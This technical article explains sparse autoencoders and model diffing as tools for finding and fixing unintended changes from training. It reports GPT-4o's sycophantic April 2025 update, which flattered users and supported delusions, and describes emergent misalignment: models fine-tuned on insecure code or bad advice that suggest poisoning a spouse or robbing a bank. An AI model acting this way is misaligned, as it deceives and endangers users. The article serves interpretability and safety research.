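# Sparse autoencoders and model diffing as tools for diagnosing and repairing large language models

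## What these tools read inside a model, and the problem they address

Sparse autoencoders and model diffing are techniques for examining the inside of a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many parts that a person can often name. Model diffing compares two models, usually the same one before and after further training, and looks for what changed. Developers want both because training can change a model in ways nobody intended, and tests find only the changes that somebody thought to test for.

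### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Staff watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

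The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the positive evaluation and user test results. Yet its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback.

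OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. One of the changes rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI reached this diagnosis after the fact by reasoning about the training recipe. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, asked whether comparing the model's internals could have caught the fault before release.

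### Tokens, layers and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. To compute these scores, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activations each hold 512 numbers.

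Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists of simple units called neurons, transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

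$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. The addition matters for everything that follows. Whatever an early layer writes can persist for later layers to read, and a researcher can add or subtract a vector of their own in the same way.

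Developers first pretrain these models to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tune them on much less data for a particular task or manner. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first fine-tunes on examples of ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. GPT-4o had been through five major updates of this kind in about a year. Dumas and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is a good subject for study because it uses far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so the change should be easier to understand than the whole model.

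### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Reading activations one neuron at a time is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it is active gives little information about what the model is processing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. The individual numbers in the residual stream are no easier to interpret, since nothing in the model's design ties a concept to any one coordinate.

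The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Overlapping directions interfere, but the interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave small networks five features to store in two dimensions and showed that such networks store more features than they have dimensions when each feature occurs rarely.

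Superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it turns on for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, although nothing is in superposition. Some recent work also finds MLP neurons easier to interpret than the early studies suggested.

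### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and only a few are active at a time, then it should be possible to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for doing this. Its dictionary has many more entries, called latents, than the activation has numbers. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list $z$ with one strength per latent:

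$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, measures the remainder against each latent's weights, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions plus the offset. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

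$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most strengths to zero. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but a count has no useful gradient for training. Designers also usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without using fewer latents.

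As a side effect, the penalty also shrinks the strengths of latents that belong in the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, a step called TopK.

In a toy example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The offset is (1, 1), the encoder uses the same three directions with no further bias, and $k$ is 1. Latent 1 is active on French text, latent 2 on recipes, and latent 3 on French recipes. The model reads a token whose activation is (4, 5).

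- Subtracting the offset leaves (3, 4).
- The strengths are 3 for latent 1, 4 for latent 2, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for latent 3.
- TopK keeps latent 3 alone.
- The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4, 5), an exact reconstruction.

Latents 1 and 2 together, at strengths 3 and 4, would have reconstructed the activation just as exactly. Their strengths add up to 7, compared with 5 for latent 3, so the penalty version of the loss is also lower for the single latent. Sparsity is the only reason to prefer latent 3 here, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the model itself treats French recipes as one thing. If the activation changes to (4, 6), latent 3 is still selected, with strength 5.8, but the reconstruction is (4.48, 5.64) and the squared error is 0.36. Real dictionaries also leave a remainder, and the analysis misses any part of a fault that lies in it.

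Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues focused on one that split 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents, and someone has to work out what each one stands for. Strictly, a "feature" is the concept that a latent appears to represent once it has been interpreted, though many papers use "feature" and "latent" interchangeably.

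To interpret a latent, researchers usually begin with the texts on which it is most active. They also look at the tokens it promotes most directly. These are the tokens whose vectors, which the model uses to compute each token's final score, lie closest to the latent's decoder direction. Because there are thousands of latents or more, a second language model has to do much of the reading. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads samples of text on which the latent is active, writes a description, and then predicts from the description alone how active the latent will be on other samples. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from 0.57, for a latent that mostly marks the number 5, to −0.11, for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object",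 a description with no predictive value.

A description can also score well while being far too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well because it covers every case in which the unit is active.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used three kinds of evidence to name a latent. GPT-5 summarised the latent's top texts as long-form political argument, but its vocabulary tokens were "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". When the researchers artificially strengthened the latent, the model wrote aggressive and incendiary text, so they named it "provocative". The top texts alone would have suggested something like "politics". Tokens can be just as unhelpful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang,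 Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) list a latent for sarcastic bad advice whose top tokens include "align", "preferably" and "mission". It seems best to treat a latent's label as a hypothesis until an experiment on the model supports it.

### Steering, ablation and planted faults

Most of this work uses two kinds of experiment. The first, steering, adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction $d$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha d$, usually at every token. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If $\alpha$ is too large in magnitude, the text becomes garbled, so Wang and colleagues limit it to values that keep incoherent answers at or below 10%.

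Ablation removes a direction's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active only on apostrophes. When they removed it, the score of the token "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe a variant called mean ablation, in which the researcher sets the activation's component along the direction to its average over many prompts.

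It is easier to judge whether these methods find the cause of a fault when the cause is already known. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they have made faulty on purpose. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a deliberately misaligned model lets people study a behaviour before it arises naturally. That work uses the system prompt to introduce the fault. Model diffing needs a change in the model itself, so researchers create its model organisms by fine-tuning.

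Many of them stem from an accidental discovery. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that, when asked, the model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment, meaning roughly how well its goals match human values, at 40. These ratings led the researchers to investigate further. The model refused a request for a napalm recipe, but in response to harmless questions it suggested electrocution for boredom and muffins laced with antifreeze for a tiresome husband.

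The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The team named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In their control experiments, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises, neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code in an educational setting produced the effect, so flawed code is not enough by itself. Other groups have since obtained higher rates by training models on bad advice. The medical, financial and sports models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts outside their training subject.

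Model diffing is appealing because it might explain behavior that no one would predict from a description of the training data, such as malice in a model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the connection might be visible in changes to the model's activations. They also concede that this is a fairly easy case, since the fault was already known and simple to provoke. GPT-4o's sycophancy was neither known nor simple to provoke before its release.

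### Where the tools came from, and the order of work

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to split natural images into basic components. They found that these components resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to small Pythia models in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published their own study weeks later.

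Model diffing began as a separate idea. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace it to an OpenAI team in 2018 and compare it to software review, where engineers read the lines that changed instead of the whole program. They contributed the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on two models at once, and first tried it on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

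The developer first trains a dictionary or takes a published one, then runs both models on the same prompts and ranks the latents by how much their activity changed. The latents that changed most may not be causing the fault, so the developer steers or ablates the highest-ranked ones and grades the resulting answers. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, the ranking has to come first because dictionaries typically hold two million latents, and generating and grading answers for every one would take too much computation. Once a suspected cause passes this test, the developer can correct it, either while the model runs or through further training. The developer then repeats the checks, because the correction also changes the model and can have side effects.

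## Choosing or training a dictionary, and what size costs and buys

Whether a developer downloads or trains a dictionary, what it can show depends on the model and layer its training activations came from, the text used to produce them, the number of latents, and how many are active at once.

### Which model and which text

For model diffing, most dictionaries come from the model before the suspect training. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They trained their dictionaries on the original models, then fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice. With this approach, the same set of latents can be used for every later version. But further training may create a direction the original model did not have, and the dictionary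 would have no latent for it. A dictionary trained on the later model could include that direction, but the developer would need a new one for each suspect version, and its latents would not line up with the old ones.

A fixed dictionary may also fit the later model badly. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B and compared its activations before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. After training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 for the raw activations but only 0.557 for the latent strengths from a 262,144-latent dictionary. Chopra interprets this as a real change that does not show in the raw activations. That may be right, but two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.960 already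 differ by 28% of their length, and part of the drop could come from a dictionary that no longer reconstructs the activations well. Measuring the reconstruction error on both models helps distinguish a real change from a poor fit.

The choice of text seems to matter too. Arditi and Chen trained on about 70% pretraining text, 30% chat and 0.5% examples of bad behaviour. They then trained three more dictionaries on one layer of Llama to test which kind of text mattered. Pretraining text alone produced substantially fewer latents related to misalignment, while chat worked well even without the bad examples. They call these results initial and are not very confident in them. OpenAI's team found such latents in GPT-4o using only pretraining text, but with 2.1 million latents and, by Arditi and Chen's count, 200 times as much training text. A developer with a smaller budget probably does better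 to include conversations like those in which a fault might appear, but can include examples of the fault itself only if the fault is already known.

### Layer, width and sparsity

For emergent misalignment, the middle layers have worked best. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with versions trained on good advice in the same fields. The latents that changed most concerned prompt format in early layers and output format in late layers. Every latent that made a well-behaved model misaligned came from a middle layer, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B or layer 31 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. Arditi and Chen had found the strongest effects in similar layers.

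The layer that changes most is not necessarily the best one to read. In Chopra's experiments, the latents drifted most at layer 22 of 26, the latest layer tested. Safety training affected the early layers more than other tasks did. Faults unlike emergent misalignment may need to be read at a different layer.

Whoever trains a dictionary chooses how many latents it has. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this number from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. Public dictionaries typically have 16 to 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

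Sparsity involves a similar trade-off, because more active latents per token improve the reconstruction but leave more to read. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doubled the number from 80 to 160 in dictionaries for Qwen3 1.7B. The share of variance reconstructed hardly changed, but the model generally performed better when run on the reconstructed activations. These dictionaries use JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it in advance.

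### Dictionaries available now

Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Chopra used dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents for the 1B model. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 latents at every layer of the 27B model. An older release, Gemma Scope, covers Gemma 2, and Llama Scope covers each layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

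Alibaba's Qwen team trained and released dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, using its own pretraining text (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*). Only the set for Qwen3.5 27B comes from a chat model. The other six come from base models, which have had no chat training, so if developers apply one of those sets to a chat model, some of the differences they find will reflect ordinary chat training. He et al. trained dictionaries on the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, and in June 2026 they promised to release the weights within months. Arditi and Chen's dictionaries cover every fourth layer of their two chat models, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosts them.

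Some of the larger options compare as follows. The weights are simply twice the number of latents times the length of the activation.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per token | Weights for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B | 262,144 | 50 | 2.8 billion |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | about 100 | 0.9 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 131,072 | 64 | 1.1 billion |
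| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 131,072 | 64 | 0.9 billion |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3.5 27B | 81,920 | 50 or 100 | 0.8 billion |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3 30B-A3B | 131,072 | 100 | 0.5 billion |

All of these are for open models. Training a dictionary requires access to the model's activations, so only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can train one for it.

### Checks before use

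The usual first check is variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary rebuilds. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a poor dictionary can have a nearly perfect score. Many models produce a few enormous values, often on the first token of a text, which attract attention and say little about the content. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. The share of variance left unexplained, $U$, is then a weighted average:

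$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{content}}$$

Here $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and $U_{\text{content}}$ is the unexplained share of the remaining variance. Dictionaries rebuild the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen2.5 7B, $1-w$ is only about 0.11%. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for that model left 33% of the content variance unexplained, and its overall score was still 99.96%. A fault could lie in the unexplained third, which barely affects the overall score.

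The remedy is to recompute the score without the dominant direction. For Gemma Scope 2, the typical unexplained share is then 2.1 times the headline figure. For Qwen-Scope it is 99 times the headline figure, mostly because its developers excluded extreme activations from training. Once Delisle and Tan removed such activations, about 0.8% of the total, the recomputed and headline figures differed by only about 3%.

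A second check is for dead latents, which never become active. They describe nothing, so the useful size of a dictionary is its number of live latents. Developers often add a second training loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, and the Qwen Team reports that almost all its dictionaries ended with a negligible number of dead latents. Anyone can count them by running a large sample of text through the model and dictionary. The sample should include the kind of text in which the fault might appear, because a latent for something rare looks dead on ordinary text.

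Labels need to be tested separately. In detection scoring, a language model uses a latent's label to predict whether a passage activates the latent. Cunningham and colleagues' procedure is similar but also predicts how strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) applied detection scoring to dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, using 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Most latents are active on well under 1% of tokens, so searching ordinary text with a label that has a middling score would produce mostly false alarms.

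A convincing label is also weak evidence that the latent matters to the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which automatic labelling produced plausible descriptions for dictionaries trained on models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

A dictionary that passes these checks can still divide concepts awkwardly. In feature splitting, a latent for a broad concept in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower latents in a larger one. If training has made a model more deceptive in general, the change might be spread over separate latents for deceptive sales talk, deceptive medical advice and so on, each rising too little to reach the top of a ranking.

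Feature absorption causes a general latent to stay inactive on some inputs it should cover. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because a latent for that word is active instead. Likewise, a latent for fraud might be inactive on fake invoices because another latent covers them. A developer who relied on the fraud latent would wrongly conclude that the model was not representing fraud there. Ablating the fraud latent would also leave the invoice latent in place, so the model's behavior might not change even if its representation of fraud was the cause.

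The random seed, which sets a dictionary's starting weights, affects which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the seed and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close match in the other dictionary. In dictionaries with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. Some of the unmatched latents had accurate descriptions, so they can't all be dismissed as noise, and any one dictionary probably lacks some interpretable features that another would contain. A diagnosis that rests on one latent may therefore be hard to reproduce, because a second team with its own dictionary may not find that latent.

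How serious this is depends on which latents fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most latents recurred almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents were rarer and more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently.

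Delisle and Tan found an exception among the latents whose removal most worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They trace this to the dominant direction. TopK does not favor one latent that points along it over several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Removing one of the several disrupts the cancellation and worsens the predictions, so the latent looks important even if it represents nothing in particular. This finding is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues because these latents make up only about 1% of the live ones.

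The correction doesn't require retraining. Delisle and Tan dropped every latent whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction was 0.01 or more, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred across seeds. For a dictionary trained from scratch, they recommend removing the dominant direction from the activations first and adding it back after reconstruction. It also seems wise to repeat a diagnosis with a dictionary from a second seed if resources allow.

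### What a larger dictionary costs

The encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every pairing of a latent with a number in the activation. Gemma 3 27B has activations of 5,376 numbers, so a dictionary of 262,144 latents has

$$2 \times 262{,}144 \times 5{,}376 \approx 2.8 \text{ billion}$$

weights for one layer. Covering all 62 layers would take about 175 billion, more than six times as many weights as the model itself, or roughly 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

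Using a dictionary takes less computation than its size suggests, because the decoder only needs the directions of the 50 or so active latents. But the encoder has to score every latent on every token, which takes about 1.4 billion multiplications per layer, roughly 5% of the model's own computation for that token. Encoding all 62 layers takes more than three times the model's own computation, which is a good reason to begin with one middle layer.

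Training also requires running the model on a lot of text. Arditi and Chen used 500 million activations for each dictionary, and they report that OpenAI's team used about 100 billion for GPT-4o.

Two studies from 2024 were the first to train dictionaries at this scale on commercial models. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and found that reconstruction error fell along a power law as they added latents and computation. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

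In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The team found that a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent if its frequency in the text exceeded roughly one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that threshold is about one occurrence per 12 million tokens.

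### Whether a larger dictionary keeps what a smaller one found

Training a larger dictionary would have little benefit if its latents were simply different from those of a smaller one. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with different seeds overlap less as they grow, and concluded that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding a few features, called atoms, from a fixed list. From this they prove a "recovery principle": with suitable sparsity, a dictionary recovers the atoms that are most common in its training text, and a larger one recovers more of them.

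In the theorem, the atoms are numbered from most to least common, $M$ is their total number, and $p_i$ is the share of texts in which atom $i$ is present. A dictionary with $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms that come after the first $m$. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, this sum shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, so a dictionary ten times as large is guaranteed to recover atoms that are ten times rarer. Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb has the same form. The guarantee is weak, though, and in simulations dictionaries recovered many more atoms than it promises.

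Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search and comparison. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger one. The larger dictionaries had a similar number of broad latents but a larger number of rare ones.

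The results also suggest a cause for splitting. In the 512-latent dictionary, a latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-latent dictionary this fell to 24%, because narrower latents were active instead, and in the largest dictionary it was back to 95%. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents, and a developer who sees it could try raising that number before training a wider dictionary.

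The two findings would be consistent with each other if a core of common latents persists across dictionaries, while larger dictionaries add more rare latents that vary from run to run. Peng and colleagues tested whether the latents of a small dictionary, which are mostly common ones, survive in a larger one. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries, which contain many rare latents, with each other. They too found that the rarest latents were the least likely to recur.

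A dictionary is therefore more likely to help diagnose common faults than rare ones. A habit like GPT-4o's flattery appears in many conversations, so even a modest dictionary may have a latent for it. A fault that appears only after an unusual trigger phrase would be far down the list, where a dictionary needs many more latents and dictionaries trained with different seeds are most likely to differ. The theorem suggests a way to capture rare faults without adding latents. An atom's place on the list depends on how common it is in the dictionary's own training text, so adding text in which the fault might appear would move its atom up. That would fit Arditi and Chen's experience with chat data, although Peng and colleagues also found that dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared only 26% to 59% of their directions.

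It isn't clear that any of this applies to the activations used for model diffing. An embedding summarises a finished text, while the residual stream at one token also holds information about position and the next word. It can contain a dominant direction of the kind Delisle and Tan describe, which isn't much like a sum of a few features. Peng and colleagues call residual streams the natural next test. One result suggests the findings may not carry over. On the outputs of attention layers in Qwen3 1.7B, He and colleagues found that their 65K dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than their 16K ones. They suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause.

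### Long transcripts

Size is a problem when interpreting a dictionary's output as well as when training it. A dictionary with 100 active latents per token produces 100,000 activations for a 1,000-token response, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls studying transcripts this way "unwieldy".

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, propose averaging the activations over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and training the dictionary on the averages:

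$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the turn. Averaging over the turn tends to cancel out details that vary from word to word, while topic, tone and behaviour remain. The SAE's design doesn't change, and each turn has about 128 active latents regardless of its length. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the chat data gave 1.58 million averages instead of 266 million single tokens. Training a dictionary of 32,768 latents took about an hour and a half on four H100 processors.

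In one example, the model outputs 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the correct answer is 88. The top per-token latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged ones included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The method also worked on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of the average training example. For a financial document, it identified macroeconomics, which the per-token dictionary missed.

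However, averaging latents over a turn loses detail. Der and colleagues gave a language model a list of latent descriptions and asked which of ten texts the list came from. The model was right 95.0% of the time with per-token latents, ranked by peak strength, and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. When asked which list described a text more completely, it chose the turn-averaged one 79.7% of the time. Claude models wrote the descriptions and did the judging, so this result partly reflects how Claude models judge completeness. The turn-averaged descriptions also scored higher on a separate measure of how closely they matched a summary of the text.

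Turn-averaged latents seem better suited to a fault like sycophancy, which belongs to a response as a whole. They are poor for finding a trigger, because a latent direction present on one token out of 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of its strength to the average. Der and colleagues also trained a single nested dictionary to handle both averages and single tokens. It reconstructed both almost as well as the specialised dictionaries, but its descriptions won only 31.5% of the comparisons for completeness, so a developer who needs both is better off with two dictionaries.

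## Comparing a model before and after training with one dictionary

The simplest way to compare two models with one dictionary is to run both on the same prompts, pass their activations through the dictionary, and see which latents are more active in the later model. The dictionary stays frozen, so each latent stands for the same direction in both models, and a developer can subtract its activation in one model from its activation in the other. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI turned this idea into a procedure that several later studies follow.

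### The procedure

The developer needs the original model, the fine-tuned model, a set of prompts on which the fine-tuned model shows the fault, and a grader, usually another language model, that measures how often the answers show it. The steps are:

1. Run both models on the prompts and record the strength of every latent.
2. Average each latent's strength for each model, subtract, and rank the latents by how much they rose.
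3. Steer with the highest-ranked latents. Keep those that most increase the fault when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the fine-tuned one.
4. Interpret the latents that remain.

Vetter and colleagues write out the quantity in step 2, which they call the activation shift. If $a_i(x_t)$ is the strength of latent $i$ on token $t$ of a text $x$ with $|x|$ tokens, then

$$Z_i(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t a_i(x_t), \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[Z_i^{\text{after}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[Z_i^{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

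where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the prompt set. Both teams leave out the system prompt. As with turn-averaged dictionaries, the averaging favours latents that stay active through a whole text, which suits a search for a change of character but not for a fault tied to a single word.

Wang and colleagues steer before they interpret, so they can still select a latent whose label sounds harmless. Vetter and colleagues first read the labels of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, then picked about 30 per model for steering. They concede that this is subjective and may miss latents whose labels do not sound like misalignment.

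### GPT-4o trained on bad advice

For the main study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. When one user asks about nosebleeds after sauna visits, for example, the subtly wrong answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand. The team added secure and insecure answers to coding requests, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each dataset.

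The team tested the resulting models on 44 prompts from the original emergent misalignment work. About a fifth concern health, and others ask how to make money quickly, what the model's political beliefs are, or what it would do as ruler of the world. The grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The team resampled refusals and answers that were garbled, off-topic or absurd. Training on any of the datasets of wrong answers or insecure code made the model misaligned, while training on the matching correct datasets did not. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

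The team trained the dictionary, which had 2.1 million latents, on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They chose the base model because they expected the representations behind this kind of generalisation to form during pretraining. They ranked the latents by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and kept the top 1,000 as candidates. One misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant latents.

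The team then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Without this cap, a latent could appear powerful only because the team had steered with it more strongly. Ten latents remained. The table gives their ranks on the 44 test prompts and on the training data.

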